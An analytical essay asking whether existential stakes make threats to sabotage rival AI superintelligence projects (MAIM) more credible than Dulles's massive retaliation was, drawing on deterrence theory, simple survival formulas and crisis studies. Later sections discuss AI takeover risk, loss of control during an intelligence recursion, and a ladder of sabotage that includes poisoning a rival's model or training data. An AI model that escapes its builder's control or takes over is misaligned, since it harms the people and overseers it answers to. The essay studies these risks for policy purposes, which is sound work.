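# Whether existential stakes make threats against AI projects more credible than massive retaliation was

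## What was massive retaliation, and why was it doubted?

Massive retaliation was the American policy, dating from 1954, of relying on the threat of nuclear attack, at places of the United States' own choosing, to deter aggression of any size. John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, announced it in a speech in New York on 12 January of that year. Criticism came within weeks, and the lasting objection was that Moscow and Beijing might not believe Washington would start a nuclear war over a small and distant place. The same doubt now applies to a proposal about artificial intelligence. Some strategists want rival powers to threaten to disable one another's AI projects, to deter a race to build AI far beyond human ability. They argue that rivals would believe this threat because the state making it would be defending its own survival.

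### The speech and the budget behind it

Dulles's speech, *The Evolution of Foreign Policy* (1954), started with money. The previous administration had met each communist move where it came, with an army in Korea, aid to Western Europe and rapid rearmament. Dulles praised much of this as emergency action but thought it would exhaust the country if it became permanent policy. Security spending had passed $50 billion a year, and taxes were close to wartime levels. An enemy who could pick the time, place and method of war would force the United States to prepare for fighting in the Arctic and the tropics, with old weapons and new ones. Dulles wanted the United States to respond "at places and with means of its own choosing", so that the military chiefs could select weapons instead of just adding more.

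He explained the idea by comparing it to protection against burglary. Householders lock their doors but do not post an armed guard in every home; they rely on the police to punish thieves well enough to deter most of them. He had made a similar argument in the 1952 election campaign, when he said that aggressors would "lose in punishment more than they can gain by aggression" (quoted in American Foreign Relations' *Deterrence The thermonuclear revolution*). Strategists call this deterrence by punishment, which means deterring an act by threatening harm in return. The armed guard stands for deterrence by denial, which means making the act unlikely to succeed. An army division on a threatened border works mainly by denial, whereas a bomber fleet that can burn the aggressor's cities works by punishment, and one fleet can cover many borders.

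Dulles still saw a role for denial. He said local defence would "always be important" and spoke of reinforcing it with "the further deterrent of massive retaliatory power". The words "massive retaliation" do not occur in the speech. Military Strategy Magazine's definition is harsher than his wording: a "direct, unrestrained nuclear response of massive scale" to communist aggression. The harsher version entered the debate instead, partly because Dulles also said that the basic decision was to depend "primarily" on a great capacity to retaliate.

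The decision he referred to was secret and about ten weeks old. On 30 October 1953 Eisenhower approved NSC 162/2, a paper in which the National Security Council (1953), the president's senior body for foreign and defence policy, named two problems: meeting the Soviet threat, and doing so without seriously weakening the American economy. The council recorded a deficit of $9.4 billion for fiscal year 1953 and estimated one of $3.8 billion for 1954. (Dulles's figure for 1954 was $11 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the council's.) Tax cuts worth $5 billion a year were due in January, and another $3 billion of revenue would lapse in April unless Congress acted. Even if the government kept or replaced that $3 billion, the council expected large deficits in the following two years. It wanted the country's military strength to come "at the lowest feasible cost" and to rest on a massive atomic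 capability. Nuclear forces were "the cheapest kind of military", as *A New Look at the New Look* in the Claremont Review of Books puts it.

The *Restatement of Basic National Security Policy*, the council paper that NSC 162/2 replaced, had gone further. It listed communist power and a serious weakening of the economy as the two principal threats to the survival of America's fundamental values and institutions. Officials could thus already stretch the language of survival to cover public finances.

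Dulles spent the following weeks explaining himself. Time's *Emphasis on Capacity* reported a press conference at which he denied ever saying that the United States would retaliate instantly. He said the essential thing "is to have the capacity to retaliate instantly". In April he wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that not every local attack would lead to nuclear bombing of Soviet or Chinese cities. The January speech supports him, since it used the word "capacity".

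The clarifications were sensible and calmed people who feared an automatic war, but they also gave an aggressor reasons to think that the United States might not send its bombers. By March, according to *Observations on Massive Retaliation* (1954), a critique in the Teaching American History archive, Eisenhower had said that the new doctrine was not new, while Dulles had reaffirmed its newness in a more modest form. When Congress and the allies asked who would decide on instant retaliation, the administration assured them that it needed their consent. *Observations* also records that Dulles conceded that using the doctrine in any given case would depend on the facts. Meanwhile, the bluntest sentence in NSC 162/2, that in a war the United States would consider nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions", stayed secret, with an instruction not to publish it unless the council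 reconsidered the matter.

### Kaufmann's objection

William Kaufmann, a political scientist who later drafted speeches and policy papers for several defence secretaries, answered Dulles the same year in an essay called "The Requirements of Deterrence". He argued that the policy lacked "an air of credibility". A threat is credible to the degree that its target, the state being threatened, believes it would be carried out. The threatening state's real intentions affect credibility only so far as the target can read them. Arms Control Wonk (2014) reproduces a Cold War maxim that a bluff the enemy takes seriously deters better than a sincere threat the enemy takes for a bluff.

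*Realistically imagining the unimaginable* (Li 2018), a thesis on the Pentagon's civilian strategists, quotes Kaufmann's three requirements for a credible threat. The enemy must believe that the threatener is able to act, that the enemy's own losses from the action would exceed his gains, and that the threatener "really would act as specified in the stated contingency". On Li's account, Kaufmann concluded that massive retaliation did not meet these requirements, and the evidence she reports concerns the third. The United States had just suffered 137,000 casualties in a three-year war in Korea without using a nuclear weapon, so an enemy had little reason to expect it to use one in the next small war.

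A simple inequality, which is not Kaufmann's own, shows how the parts fit together. Let G be what the target hopes to gain, C the harm it would suffer from retaliation, and p the probability it assigns to retaliation. The threat deters when p × C is greater than G. The best argument for massive retaliation is that it made C enormous. If C is a thousand times G, p need only exceed one in a thousand, so even a slight chance of losing its cities may well deter a government from pursuing a small gain.

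However, p falls as C grows. The target estimates p by asking what the threatener would do after deterrence had failed, when the small prize was already lost and the only remaining choice was whether to start a nuclear war over it. The threatener would then weigh the cost of acting against its stakes, meaning what it would lose by not acting. When the stakes are small and a nuclear war would hurt both sides, a sane government holds back. The target knows this, so it doubts a threat to start such a destructive war.

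Kaufmann's remedy was more conventional force. He wanted the United States to show that it could and would intervene with ordinary armies in peripheral areas, as it had in Korea, because it would plausibly do so again. He accepted that this was expensive, but judged in a later essay that "a hundred Koreas would still be cheaper" than a nuclear exchange with the Soviet Union. Dulles had called this policy unaffordable, and much of their dispute was over what the country could pay. Kaufmann thought it could spend far more on defence than it did.

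Soviet weapons made the problem worse each year. In 1953 the National Security Council believed that Soviet bombers could reach the United States only on one-way missions but could still do serious damage, and might soon be able to cripple American industry. The council expected a time of "atomic plenty" in which neither side could prevent major retaliation by the other. Each side would then have a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A country that can destroy its enemy's bombers on the ground may threaten nuclear war at tolerable risk to itself. Once the enemy can retaliate, carrying out the threat means accepting a nuclear attack in return, so the country making it would have to value the disputed place above its own cities.

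At the end of the 1950s, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter stressed in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that a second-strike capability is not automatic. He thought the balance between the two powers was precarious and that each would have to work continually to keep its forces able to survive a first strike. Still, Soviet nuclear forces were clearly growing. By the end of 1954, a draft successor to NSC 162/2, the National Security Council's *Basic National Security Policy*, described the communist challenge, including Soviet progress toward nuclear plenty, as a greater peril than any the United States had ever faced.

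The council anticipated Kaufmann's objection in outline more than two months before Dulles gave his speech in New York. It wrote in NSC 162/2, the secret paper on which the policy rested, that as general war grew more devastating for both sides, the threat of it "becomes less available as a sanction against local aggression".

The standard examples became Hungary, where Soviet troops crushed an uprising in 1956, and Quemoy, a small island group that the Chinese Nationalists held just off the mainland coast and that Communist China shelled in 1954–55 and again in 1958. The United States could have lost either dispute and remained as safe at home as before. The National Security Council had already judged that only Soviet consent or war would detach a major satellite from the Soviet bloc, and that losing one would not decisively change Soviet military power. It listed Formosa (Taiwan), the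 Nationalists' main base, among the places where an attack would probably compel an American military response, but it did not mention Quemoy. To believe a nuclear threat over such places, the target had to believe that Washington would risk a great deal for very little.

### How much of the threat failed

Few people doubted, however, that the United States would answer a nuclear attack on its own territory in kind. The economist Thomas Schelling later wrote in *The Art of Commitment* that threats to defend the homeland are "inherently credible, even if unspoken", while a state has to work to make others believe that it would fight abroad. He called the national boundary a very tentative approximation of the line between the two. The credibility of threats to defend Western Europe lay somewhere between that of threats to defend the homeland and that of threats to defend Quemoy. The council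 regarded America's manifest determination to use its atomic weapons as the main deterrent to an attack on Western Europe. This was a case of extended deterrence, the threat of force to protect an ally instead of oneself.

The record is open to dispute for less important places, including Korea. Dulles claimed in his speech that the fighting there had stopped because the enemy faced the possibility that it might spread beyond the limits he had chosen. Kaufmann drew the opposite lesson from the war. Both lessons could be right, since China may have feared a nuclear attack that Washington would never have ordered, but historians have argued since the 1950s about whether China did fear one. *Atomic Diplomacy* (1988), an article in the journal *International Security*, cites a restatement of Dulles's case, also from 1988, and describes the reading that grew out of the early quarrel as "essentially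 partisan". Historians have also studied Quemoy, and Jones lists H. W. Brands's "Testing Massive Retaliation" among other studies in a history of the period's nuclear planning. Even where no attack came, that is weak evidence that the threat prevented one. The council doubted in 1953 that Moscow would deliberately start a general war, and its reasons included unrest in the satellites and the change of leadership after Stalin's death as well as American retaliation.

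Governments nevertheless acted as if the critics were partly right. After the American deployments to Lebanon and the Formosa area, Time quoted a defender of the policy who said that power and will were useless without each other, and that the country needed less drastic ways than general nuclear war to meet "limited probings". During the Berlin crisis of 1961, President Kennedy built up conventional forces in Europe "to have a wider choice than humiliation or all-out nuclear action", as quoted in American Foreign Relations' *Deterrence Massive retaliation questioned*. He also kept the nuclear guarantee to West Berlin.

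### The question about AI

The critics' case rested on the size of the stakes, which some strategists think AI has changed. A superintelligence bid is an attempt by one state, or a company in it, to build AI far beyond human ability before rivals can. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), proposed in 2025, would have rivals deter such bids by threatening to disable the projects. If a successful bid would let its owner dominate or destroy the others, each of them faces existential stakes, meaning it could lose its independence or its physical existence. A threat to strike a data centre would then look less like a threat to defend Quemoy and more like a threat to defend the homeland, which almost everyone found credible in 1954.

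The question is whether the claim that a rival's bid for superintelligence endangers a state's survival makes that state's threat to attack the project more credible than massive retaliation was. A further question is whether the answer holds if the danger is uncertain, if the two sides see it differently, or if the attack might not remove it. A threat is credible if its target believes it. This is separate from whether making the threat is wise and from whether it works, since a government may believe a threat and press on regardless.

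## How far do stakes decide whether a threat is believed?

People doubted Dulles's policy because they compared what a place like Quemoy was worth with the damage a nuclear war would do. Daniel Ellsberg (1968) made this comparison more exact in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in March 1959, by treating a threat as a game between two players. The victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept a refusal or punish it. Punishing usually harms the threatener too, so most threats are somewhat implausible from the start. How plausible the threatener must make the threat depends on what it wants the victim to give up.

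The Daily Beast's *The GOP Masters of the Credible Threat* retells Ellsberg's example of a bank robber who threatens to blow up himself and the teller. The teller hands over the cash. The robber then notices that there is more money than he thought and demands the rest. This time the teller refuses, although the threat is no less believable than before. To illustrate why with invented numbers, suppose the teller counts giving up the first pile as a loss of 1 and dying as a loss of 100. The teller should hand over the first pile if the threat seems more than 1% likely to be real. If giving up the second pile is a loss of 20, the teller should refuse unless the chance looks higher than 20%.

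Strategists call this break-even figure the critical risk. The defender making the threat has one too, which is the largest chance of disaster it will run to avoid losing what is at stake. In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), Glenn Snyder argued that an aggressor has to work through the defender's calculation to judge how likely each response is, so it discounts threats from a defender whose critical risk is low.

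Ellsberg listed four ways round the problem. A threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that it loses by backing down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational, as he thought Hitler did by actually being irrational. Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff* quotes Schelling's example of pedestrians who walk against the lights and stop the trucks, though a collision would hurt the pedestrians far more than the drivers. Large stakes are therefore not the only thing that makes a threat believable. But Ellsberg's devices mostly make up for the lack of a good reason to act once the threat has failed. A forfeit, for example, makes backing down worse for the threatener. If a state's survival really depended on stopping a rival, backing down would be ruinous anyway, and the state would not need a forfeit.

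### Whose stakes are larger

A state with a large stake may still not be believed if the other side has more at stake. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, distinguish a state's absolute interests from its relative ones. Absolute interests limit how much it is willing to lose, so a government with little at stake seems to be bluffing whatever its opponent wants. Relative interests affect which side gives way. When each side can destroy the other even after absorbing an attack, a few thousand more warheads bring no real advantage, and only relative interests can give one side the upper hand in bargaining.

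The political scientist Robert Jervis described this as a balance of resolve. He argued, most fully in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), that it usually favours the state defending the status quo, because people take greater risks to keep what they have than to gain something new. If both sides understand this, the defender's threats are more believable than the challenger's even before either side takes military action.

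When one state threatens another's AI project, both can claim to be defending the status quo. The threatener can say it is defending a world in which nobody has superintelligence. The target can reply that it is building computers on its own soil, as it did last year, and that only the threat is new. The same difficulty arose in the Cold War. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, recounts a dispute over American threats against China in the 1950s. Washington thought it was protecting Taiwan from attack, while the political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein pointed out that Beijing saw an attempt to make it accept the division of its country. If each side thinks it is the defender, the balance of resolve favours neither, and each may expect the other to give way.

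The dispute matters because most scholars think compellence is harder than deterrence. Compellence means threatening force to make a state stop or undo something it is already doing. Sechser collects several reasons why it may be harder. Schelling thought a compellent threat was less believable because the threatener has to make the first move towards violence, whereas in deterrence the other side does. A state that gives in to compellence may also invite further demands. It is visibly humiliated, while a state that heeds a deterrent threat can pretend it never meant to act. Psychologists add that people resist giving up a possession more than forgoing a gain.

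Sechser classes a threat as compellence if it demands a material change. He leaves out Zhou Enlai's 1950 warning against crossing into North Korea because American troops had not yet crossed. By that rule, a warning not to begin a superintelligence bid would count as deterrence, while a demand to halt one under way, or to dismantle a data centre, would count as compellence. A threatener who waits for clear evidence of a dangerous project will often be left with only compellence, the harder kind of threat.

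### A test for survival

The idea of critical risk can give a simple test for a state that fears for its existence. Let p now be the chance that the state is lost if it does nothing, s the chance that a strike ends the danger, and c the chance that striking gets the state destroyed, through retaliation or the war that follows.

If the state waits, it survives with probability

1 − p

If it strikes, it has to come through two dangers. The original one remains only if the strike fails, so its probability falls from p to p(1 − s). The state must also escape destruction in return, which it does with probability 1 − c. If the two dangers are independent, it survives with probability

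(1 − p(1 − s))(1 − c)

Striking pays when the second figure exceeds the first. Rearranged, the condition is

p > c / [1 − (1 − s)(1 − c)]

The expression in square brackets is the chance that the strike ends the danger, brings destruction, or both. If it does neither, the state is back where it would have been had it waited. The threshold is therefore the risk of destruction divided by the chance that striking makes any difference. A strike that is sure to work (s = 1) is worthwhile whenever p is greater than c, but one that cannot work (s = 0) is never worthwhile, however desperate the state is.

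Suppose first that the dispute is over islands, again with invented numbers. Losing them would leave the homeland safe, so p is zero and any strike that carries a risk lowers the chance of survival. But the islands are still worth something, say 1% as much as the homeland. The state will certainly lose them if it waits. A strike will certainly save them, but it carries a 5% risk of national destruction. If the homeland is worth 1, a state that waits keeps 1.00, while a state that strikes has a 95% chance of keeping 1.01, which is worth about 0.96. The expected net loss from striking is roughly four times the value of the islands. Even with a strike certain to save them, the state should accept a risk of just under 1% at most. For massive retaliation to be credible, Moscow and Beijing had to believe that Washington would strike even when it expected to lose more than it could save.

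For a rival's superintelligence bid, suppose p = 0.9, s = 0.7 and c = 0.4, which are also invented numbers. If the state waits, it has a 10% chance of survival. If it strikes, it cuts the original danger from 90% to 27% and then has a 60% chance of escaping destruction, so it survives with probability 0.73 × 0.6, or about 44%. The threshold for p is about 0.49, well below 0.9, so the state should strike despite the strike's own 40% risk of ruin. With these values of p and s, striking would improve the odds of survival until that risk reached about 86%, compared with 1% for the islands.

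This is a serious argument, and the strongest one, for saying that existential stakes make threats believable. A government in the second position can show its rival the numbers, without having to seem mad or give up its freedom to back down. However, the result depends on all three numbers, and calling the stakes existential does not determine any of them. The test also counts only whether the state survives, so it ignores deaths in a war that the state survives. It compares only striking now with doing nothing, when a real government could also wait for better information, bargain, or speed up its own project.

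Most importantly, the test describes when a threatener would want to act, which the target may misjudge. Suppose the target thinks its rival puts p at only 0.3. With s and c unchanged, the target will expect the rival to hold back and will disbelieve the threat, even if the rival privately puts p at 0.9. Karl Mueller makes a related point about attacks on AI projects in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, regardless of what it can actually do.

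### Evidence from efforts to protect other states

Researchers have tried to measure the effect of stakes since the 1960s, mostly in cases of extended deterrence. *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (Huth and Russett, 1984) examined 54 such cases between 1900 and 1980. Deterrence succeeded more often when the defender had close economic and political ties with the state it was protecting, and when the local military balance favoured the defender. Alliances, the overall strategic balance, possession of nuclear weapons and the defender's firmness in earlier crises had no systematic effect.

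The finding supports the view that stakes matter if trade and arms sales are a fair measure of how much a defender cares, though Huth and Russett admit they are a rough one. Huth later studied 58 cases in *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War* (1988) and found that deterrence was stronger when the defender could deny the attacker a quick and decisive victory. Attackers seem to consider both whether the defender cares and whether it could do anything useful about the attack.

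These results have not proved stable. Signorino and Tarar (2006) reanalysed extended deterrence with a statistical model in which each side anticipates the other's choice. They found that trade and arms transfers still influenced decisions, but so did nuclear weapons and alliances, which Huth and Russett had found unimportant for success. Researchers disagreed even more about the cases themselves. Fearon (2002) reports in *Selection Effects and Deterrence* that Huth and Russett counted 34 successes in 58 cases, while Lebow and Stein accepted only ten of those cases as real deterrence encounters and at most two of the ten as successes.

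Fearon thinks both pairs of researchers overlooked how governments decide whether to start a crisis, which matters for any threat that rests on existential stakes. A government that expects little resistance may start one on a whim, hoping for an easy gain, but a government that expects a fight will do so only if it wants the prize badly enough to risk one. The most credible threats made during crises will therefore tend to face the most determined opponents and to fail. Lebow and Stein had kept mainly the cases in which both sides had serious intentions, so we should expect them to find a low success rate.

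July 1914 is his main example. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, apparently thought Russia was about as likely as not to intervene if Austria attacked Serbia, and he backed Austria regardless. When Russia began to mobilise, German leaders quickly believed that it would fight, but they went ahead anyway. They had thought Britain less likely to intervene and doubted its signals for longer. Yet after a clear British warning reached Berlin on the night of 29 July, Bethmann twice cabled Vienna to urge restraint, too late to have any effect. The British threat came closer to changing German policy even though German leaders had found it less credible than the Russian one.

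Credibility did not cause the failure, and Fearon expects a more credible threat to work better in any single case, other things being equal. But the argument means that nobody can infer how credible threats were from how often they succeeded. A government that launched a superintelligence bid knowing that its rivals considered the bid a mortal danger would have shown that it was willing to run a serious risk of attack, so it might carry on even if it completely believed their later threats.

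### Evidence from crises between nuclear powers

Close studies of single crises give more direct evidence of what leaders believed. Daryl Press's *Calculating Credibility* (2005) examined German assessments of Britain and France before the Second World War, and American and British assessments of the Soviet Union in the Berlin and Cuban crises. Press found that leaders judged a threat by the other side's present power and interests, not by its record of keeping its word. Khrushchev set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, yet Western officials did not dismiss his next threat, because Soviet forces were growing. This suggests that a threat to attack AI projects could be believed even if whoever made it had never attacked one. The finding supports the importance of stakes less directly, because Soviet power changed much more than Soviet interests did over Berlin.

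Richard Betts's *Nuclear Blackmail and Nuclear Balance* (1987) compared Cold War crises in which leaders hinted at nuclear use. Betts asked whether the balance of interests or the balance of nuclear forces better explained what leaders did, and found that neither explained it well. He concluded that American presidents were not consciously bluffing when they made nuclear threats, but were also not prepared for the consequences if the threats failed. Even the leader making a threat may not know whether they would carry it out, and the target then has no settled intention to detect.

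The largest body of evidence concerns compellence. Sechser's data cover 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one or more states demanded a material change and threatened force. In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) used these data to test whether nuclear weapons help a state get its way. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20% of the time, and other challengers 32%. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, it succeeded 16% of the time. After controlling for conventional power, stakes and other factors, they estimated the chance of success at 29% for nuclear challengers and 41% for the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant.

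Sechser and Fuhrmann explain the result as Kaufmann explained the weakness of massive retaliation. Using nuclear weapons would do a state enormous political damage, and a state making a demand rarely has enough at stake to justify that, so targets can doubt the threat. American threats failed to free the crew of the *Pueblo* from North Korea in 1968 and the embassy hostages in Tehran in 1979, although either target could have given way with little material loss.

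*Standoffs* treats demands about territory or leadership as high-stakes, and these made up 51% of nuclear powers' threats, compared with 72% of other states'. This counts against the objection that nuclear powers fail more often because they pick harder fights. Nuclear powers also had no consistent advantage in either high-stakes or lower-stakes demands. But this check does not account for how much each state demands, a problem described in a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. If strong states demand 90% of what is in dispute, weak states demand 30%, and half of each group's demands succeed, the success rates are identical but the strong states gain far more. A contributor to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* adds that ambitious states and states in dangerous places are more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, which could distort any comparison between nuclear and non-nuclear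 states.

A more basic limit is that "high stakes" in these data means something like the Falkland Islands or the removal of Manuel Noriega in Panama. Sechser and Fuhrmann think that nuclear threats can be credible in self-defence, and say that a coercer's survival is "rarely at stake". The figures are therefore good evidence that nuclear weapons add little to threats over stakes like these, but they are not evidence for or against the claim that a state would be believed if its survival were at stake.

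Downes and Glaser looked only at compellent demands that came with an explicit or implied nuclear threat. They found just ten since 1945 and judged three of them plausible successes: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the American threat over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969, which hinted at a strike on China's nuclear facilities. Ordinary threats by non-nuclear states succeed at about the same rate, though ten cases are far too few to establish a rate. The cases do show that nuclear threats can sometimes work. Downes and Glaser expect success mainly when the threatener has large interests and can reveal them, or when the threat surprises the target.

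Revealing interests may matter as much as having them. In Sechser's data, targets complied fully in half of the 162 episodes in which the challenger mobilised or displayed its forces, but in only six of the 48 in which it did not. These counts include cases where the challenger also used force. Challengers may well have mobilised more often when they cared more, so the gap does not measure the effect of mobilising alone. But it fits Fearon's account of signals, in which an action is informative if a bluffer would be less willing to take it than a state that means to fight. A government that fears superintelligence would have to show its fear through such an action, because its target cannot see p.

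### What governments say they would fight for

Because there are so few recorded cases in which a coercer's survival was at stake, this section also looks at declared policy. In 1996 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on whether international law allowed the threat or use of nuclear weapons. It found that both would generally be contrary to the law of armed conflict. The one circumstance in which it could not reach a definite conclusion was an extreme case of self-defence in which "the very survival of a State would be at stake". The judges split seven to seven on this paragraph, and the president's casting vote carried it.

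National doctrines make a similar distinction, though less sharply. Russia's nuclear policy of 2020 allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack when the existence of the state was in danger. In November 2024 Russia lowered this threshold to a critical threat to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. France reserves its nuclear weapons for the defence of its vital interests, which it deliberately leaves undefined. The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 refers to extreme circumstances and to defending the vital interests of the United States and its allies and partners, which cover much more than national survival.

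These texts are evidence that governments expect their threats to be more believable when they tie them to survival or something close to it. They are weaker evidence that rivals believe such threats, because a government can call a new danger a matter of survival with little effort, as Washington did with a weakened economy in 1953. A government that is bluffing can make the same claim just as easily as one that means it.

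## Why might a superintelligence project threaten a rival's survival?

A claim that survival is at stake makes a threat more credible only if the target can see reasons for the claim. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it, and could then dominate every other state, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. A rival therefore has reason to fear for its survival even if it doesn't know which will happen.

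### How a small lead could become a large one

The argument depends on one state getting far ahead of the others. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one state could gain a decisive lead when the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a few months might be enough if the leader starts an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Its owner could run 10,000 copies of it day and night, and each advance would produce better AI researchers for the next round.

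An example with invented numbers shows how a short lead could grow. Suppose one country starts a recursion six months before its rival, and its research then goes ten times as fast. By the time the rival starts its own, the leader has made another five years of progress at the old pace. The rival can then speed up too, but it is still six months behind, which now amounts to five years of research at the old pace. The leader has those six months to use its advantage.

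Nobody has run a full recursion, so the size of the speed-up can only be forecast. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most leading AI companies are planning for a full recursion, and that states cannot base their security on the hope that the companies are wrong. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, says in lectures that he expects much faster progress within a year or two as AI starts to automate AI research (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

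### What the leader could do with it

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a large lead to produce "superweapons", which would give their owner overwhelming military advantages. Hendrycks and Khoja's examples are advanced missile defences, new kinds of drones, and cyberweapons that could cause comprehensive destruction. They put more weight on speed than on any one weapon, since the leader could keep developing and fielding new ones faster than its rivals could respond. An article in Lawfare illustrates the same point with a scenario in which the Allies in the Second World War have tens of millions of Robert Oppenheimers, and gain tens of millions more with every data centre they build.

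A rival with a nuclear second-strike capability, however, is hard to dominate, no matter how good its enemy's drones are. To threaten its survival, the superweapons would have to take that capability away, for instance by shooting down the missiles that survived a first strike or by stopping the order to launch them. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with sole possession of superintelligence might manage this, and could then obliterate its rivals. If it could not take away their second-strike capability, its rivals might still lose markets, influence and perhaps wars abroad, but they would probably keep their independence. Superintelligence might threaten states without nuclear weapons much sooner, because they would have less protection.

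### If the builder loses control

A state that could gain its lead by having AI systems design their successors could also lose control of them. The work would happen at great speed with very little human oversight, and Hendrycks and Khoja quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's remark that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. They think even the state's allies would have good reason to be alarmed.

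Some of the people who build these systems share the fear. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reported in September 2026 that Evan Hubinger, who leads the work of making Anthropic's systems safe, put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than one in ten within a decade. Christiano thinks that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, an AI takeover would be about as likely as not, though he hopes they will do better. *We're all going to die*, an essay by a political scientist, rightly warns against reading such figures as measured odds, because there are no past cases to calculate them from. But they matter for credibility. A threatener that says it fears a rival's project can point to warnings from the engineers working on such projects, which the target will find harder to dismiss than the threatener's own speeches. (Some observers do dismiss them, as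 marketing.)

The same essay cites Nathan Sears's argument that each state's survival increasingly depends on what other states do, whether or not they recognise it. It also argues that probably no one could deter a misaligned AI, because it would have no cities or population to lose. Any threat would therefore have to influence the builder before the builder lost control of the AI.

A short formula puts the two dangers together. Let b be the chance that the project produces superintelligence, k the chance that the builder keeps control of it, u the chance that a builder in control would end the rival's independence, and v the chance that an uncontrolled AI would destroy the rival. The rival's chance of being lost if it does nothing, the p in the earlier survival test, is then

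p = b[ku + (1 − k)v]

If u and v are both 0.8, p is 0.8 × b whatever the value of k. The builder therefore cannot reassure its rival by making the AI easier to control, because better control replaces one danger with an equal one. The builder does not fear its own victory, so its own u is zero. With these invented numbers, if b is 1 and k is 0.9, the rival faces an 80% chance of ruin and the builder faces 8%.

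### MAIM and its ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a threatened state would sabotage a rival's superintelligence project rather than wait for it to succeed, and that the prospect of sabotage would discourage the rival from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). They say the AI superpowers are already in this position, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. They also want governments to make the arrangement more orderly by telling one another how they would escalate and, later, by allowing inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that this would hold off a destabilising project for some years, until states could agree on something more stable.

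The threatener has a ladder of actions to choose from, starting with the least violent.

| Step | What the threatener does | How the threat would deter |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Learns what the rival is building and where it is vulnerable | Prepares the later steps |
| Covert sabotage | Uses insiders or hackers to spoil the model, its training data or the training process | Denial |
| Open cyberattack | Disables the cooling or power supply of data centres | Denial |
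| Physical attack | Destroys data centres | Denial |
| Wider hostilities | Threatens assets that have nothing to do with AI | Punishment |

Hendrycks and colleagues think some leaders might consider physical attacks on data centres if the earlier steps failed, but call such attacks "likely unnecessary". They reserve wider hostilities for dire circumstances. This last step is the one that resembles massive retaliation, because it threatens to harm the target in other ways until the target gives up its project, much as Dulles threatened to punish an aggressor far from the place it had attacked.

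Hendrycks has described the threat both as punishment and as denial. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, he and Schmidt wrote that the United States must make clear that a destabilising project "will provoke retaliation". Six months later he and Khoja wrote that MAIM "doesn't depend on retaliation", because states would disrupt a project they saw as an imminent threat before any attack occurred. Denial fits most steps of the escalation ladder better than punishment does.

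The steps also differ in how much their credibility depends on existential stakes. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that intelligence agencies spy on rivals, and military hackers prepare attacks on rivals' computers, even when little is at stake. A threat of covert sabotage is believable largely because sabotage takes few resources and is deniable. Bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start a war, so the threatener needs an exceptional reason to act. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* argues that Beijing would physically attack American data centres only if it was sure that the United States was on the verge of superintelligence, expected Washington to use it aggressively to disempower China, and judged the likely American retaliation worth accepting. The existential argument bears mainly on the second of these conditions.

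### Why promises would not remove the fear

Hendrycks and Khoja note that Russia would take no comfort from a promise by the United States to use superintelligence peacefully. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon explains why a promise may fail even between states that understand each other's motives perfectly. He calls this a commitment problem. No higher authority enforces bargains between states, so a state cannot bind itself to give up an advantage it will have later.

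In his model, a rising state and a declining state divide something valuable every year, without end. The rising state chooses the division, and the declining state can accept it or go to war. The winner of a war gets its way in every later year. Let w₁ be the rising state's chance of winning a war this year and w₂ its higher chance from next year on. K is the harm war would do to the declining state, and δ is the value of a gain next year relative to the same gain this year.

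Suppose, using invented numbers, that having everything for one year is worth 1 and the discount factor δ is 0.9, so having everything for ever is worth 10. War costs each side 1. The declining state has a 50% chance of winning now but only a 20% chance from next year. If it fights now, it can expect half of 10 minus the cost of war, which is 4. Both states would prefer an equal split for ever, which would give each of them 5. Next year, though, the declining state could expect only 1 from a war, and the rising state will leave it no more than that. Even if the rising state hands over everything this year, the declining state gets 1 now and the equivalent of 0.9 from all later years, or 1.9 in total, so it does better to attack.

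Fearon's general condition for a preventive attack is

δw₂ − w₁ > K(1 − δ)²

This applies as long as the declining state would still rather fight next year than give up everything. The left side is roughly the expected shift in power, and the right side is the cost of war. In the example, the shift is 0.22, far greater than the cost of 0.01. Powell (2006) later found the same basic mechanism behind the other commitment problems Fearon had described.

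*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this reasoning to superintelligence. The essay puts the chance that a state building it alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage at more than 50%, based on judgement rather than calculation. Other countries could not punish such a state for breaking its treaties, so their sovereignty would depend on its goodwill. They might happily accept a rival's superintelligence if they were sure of sharing the wealth and keeping their independence, but nobody knows how to give them that assurance.

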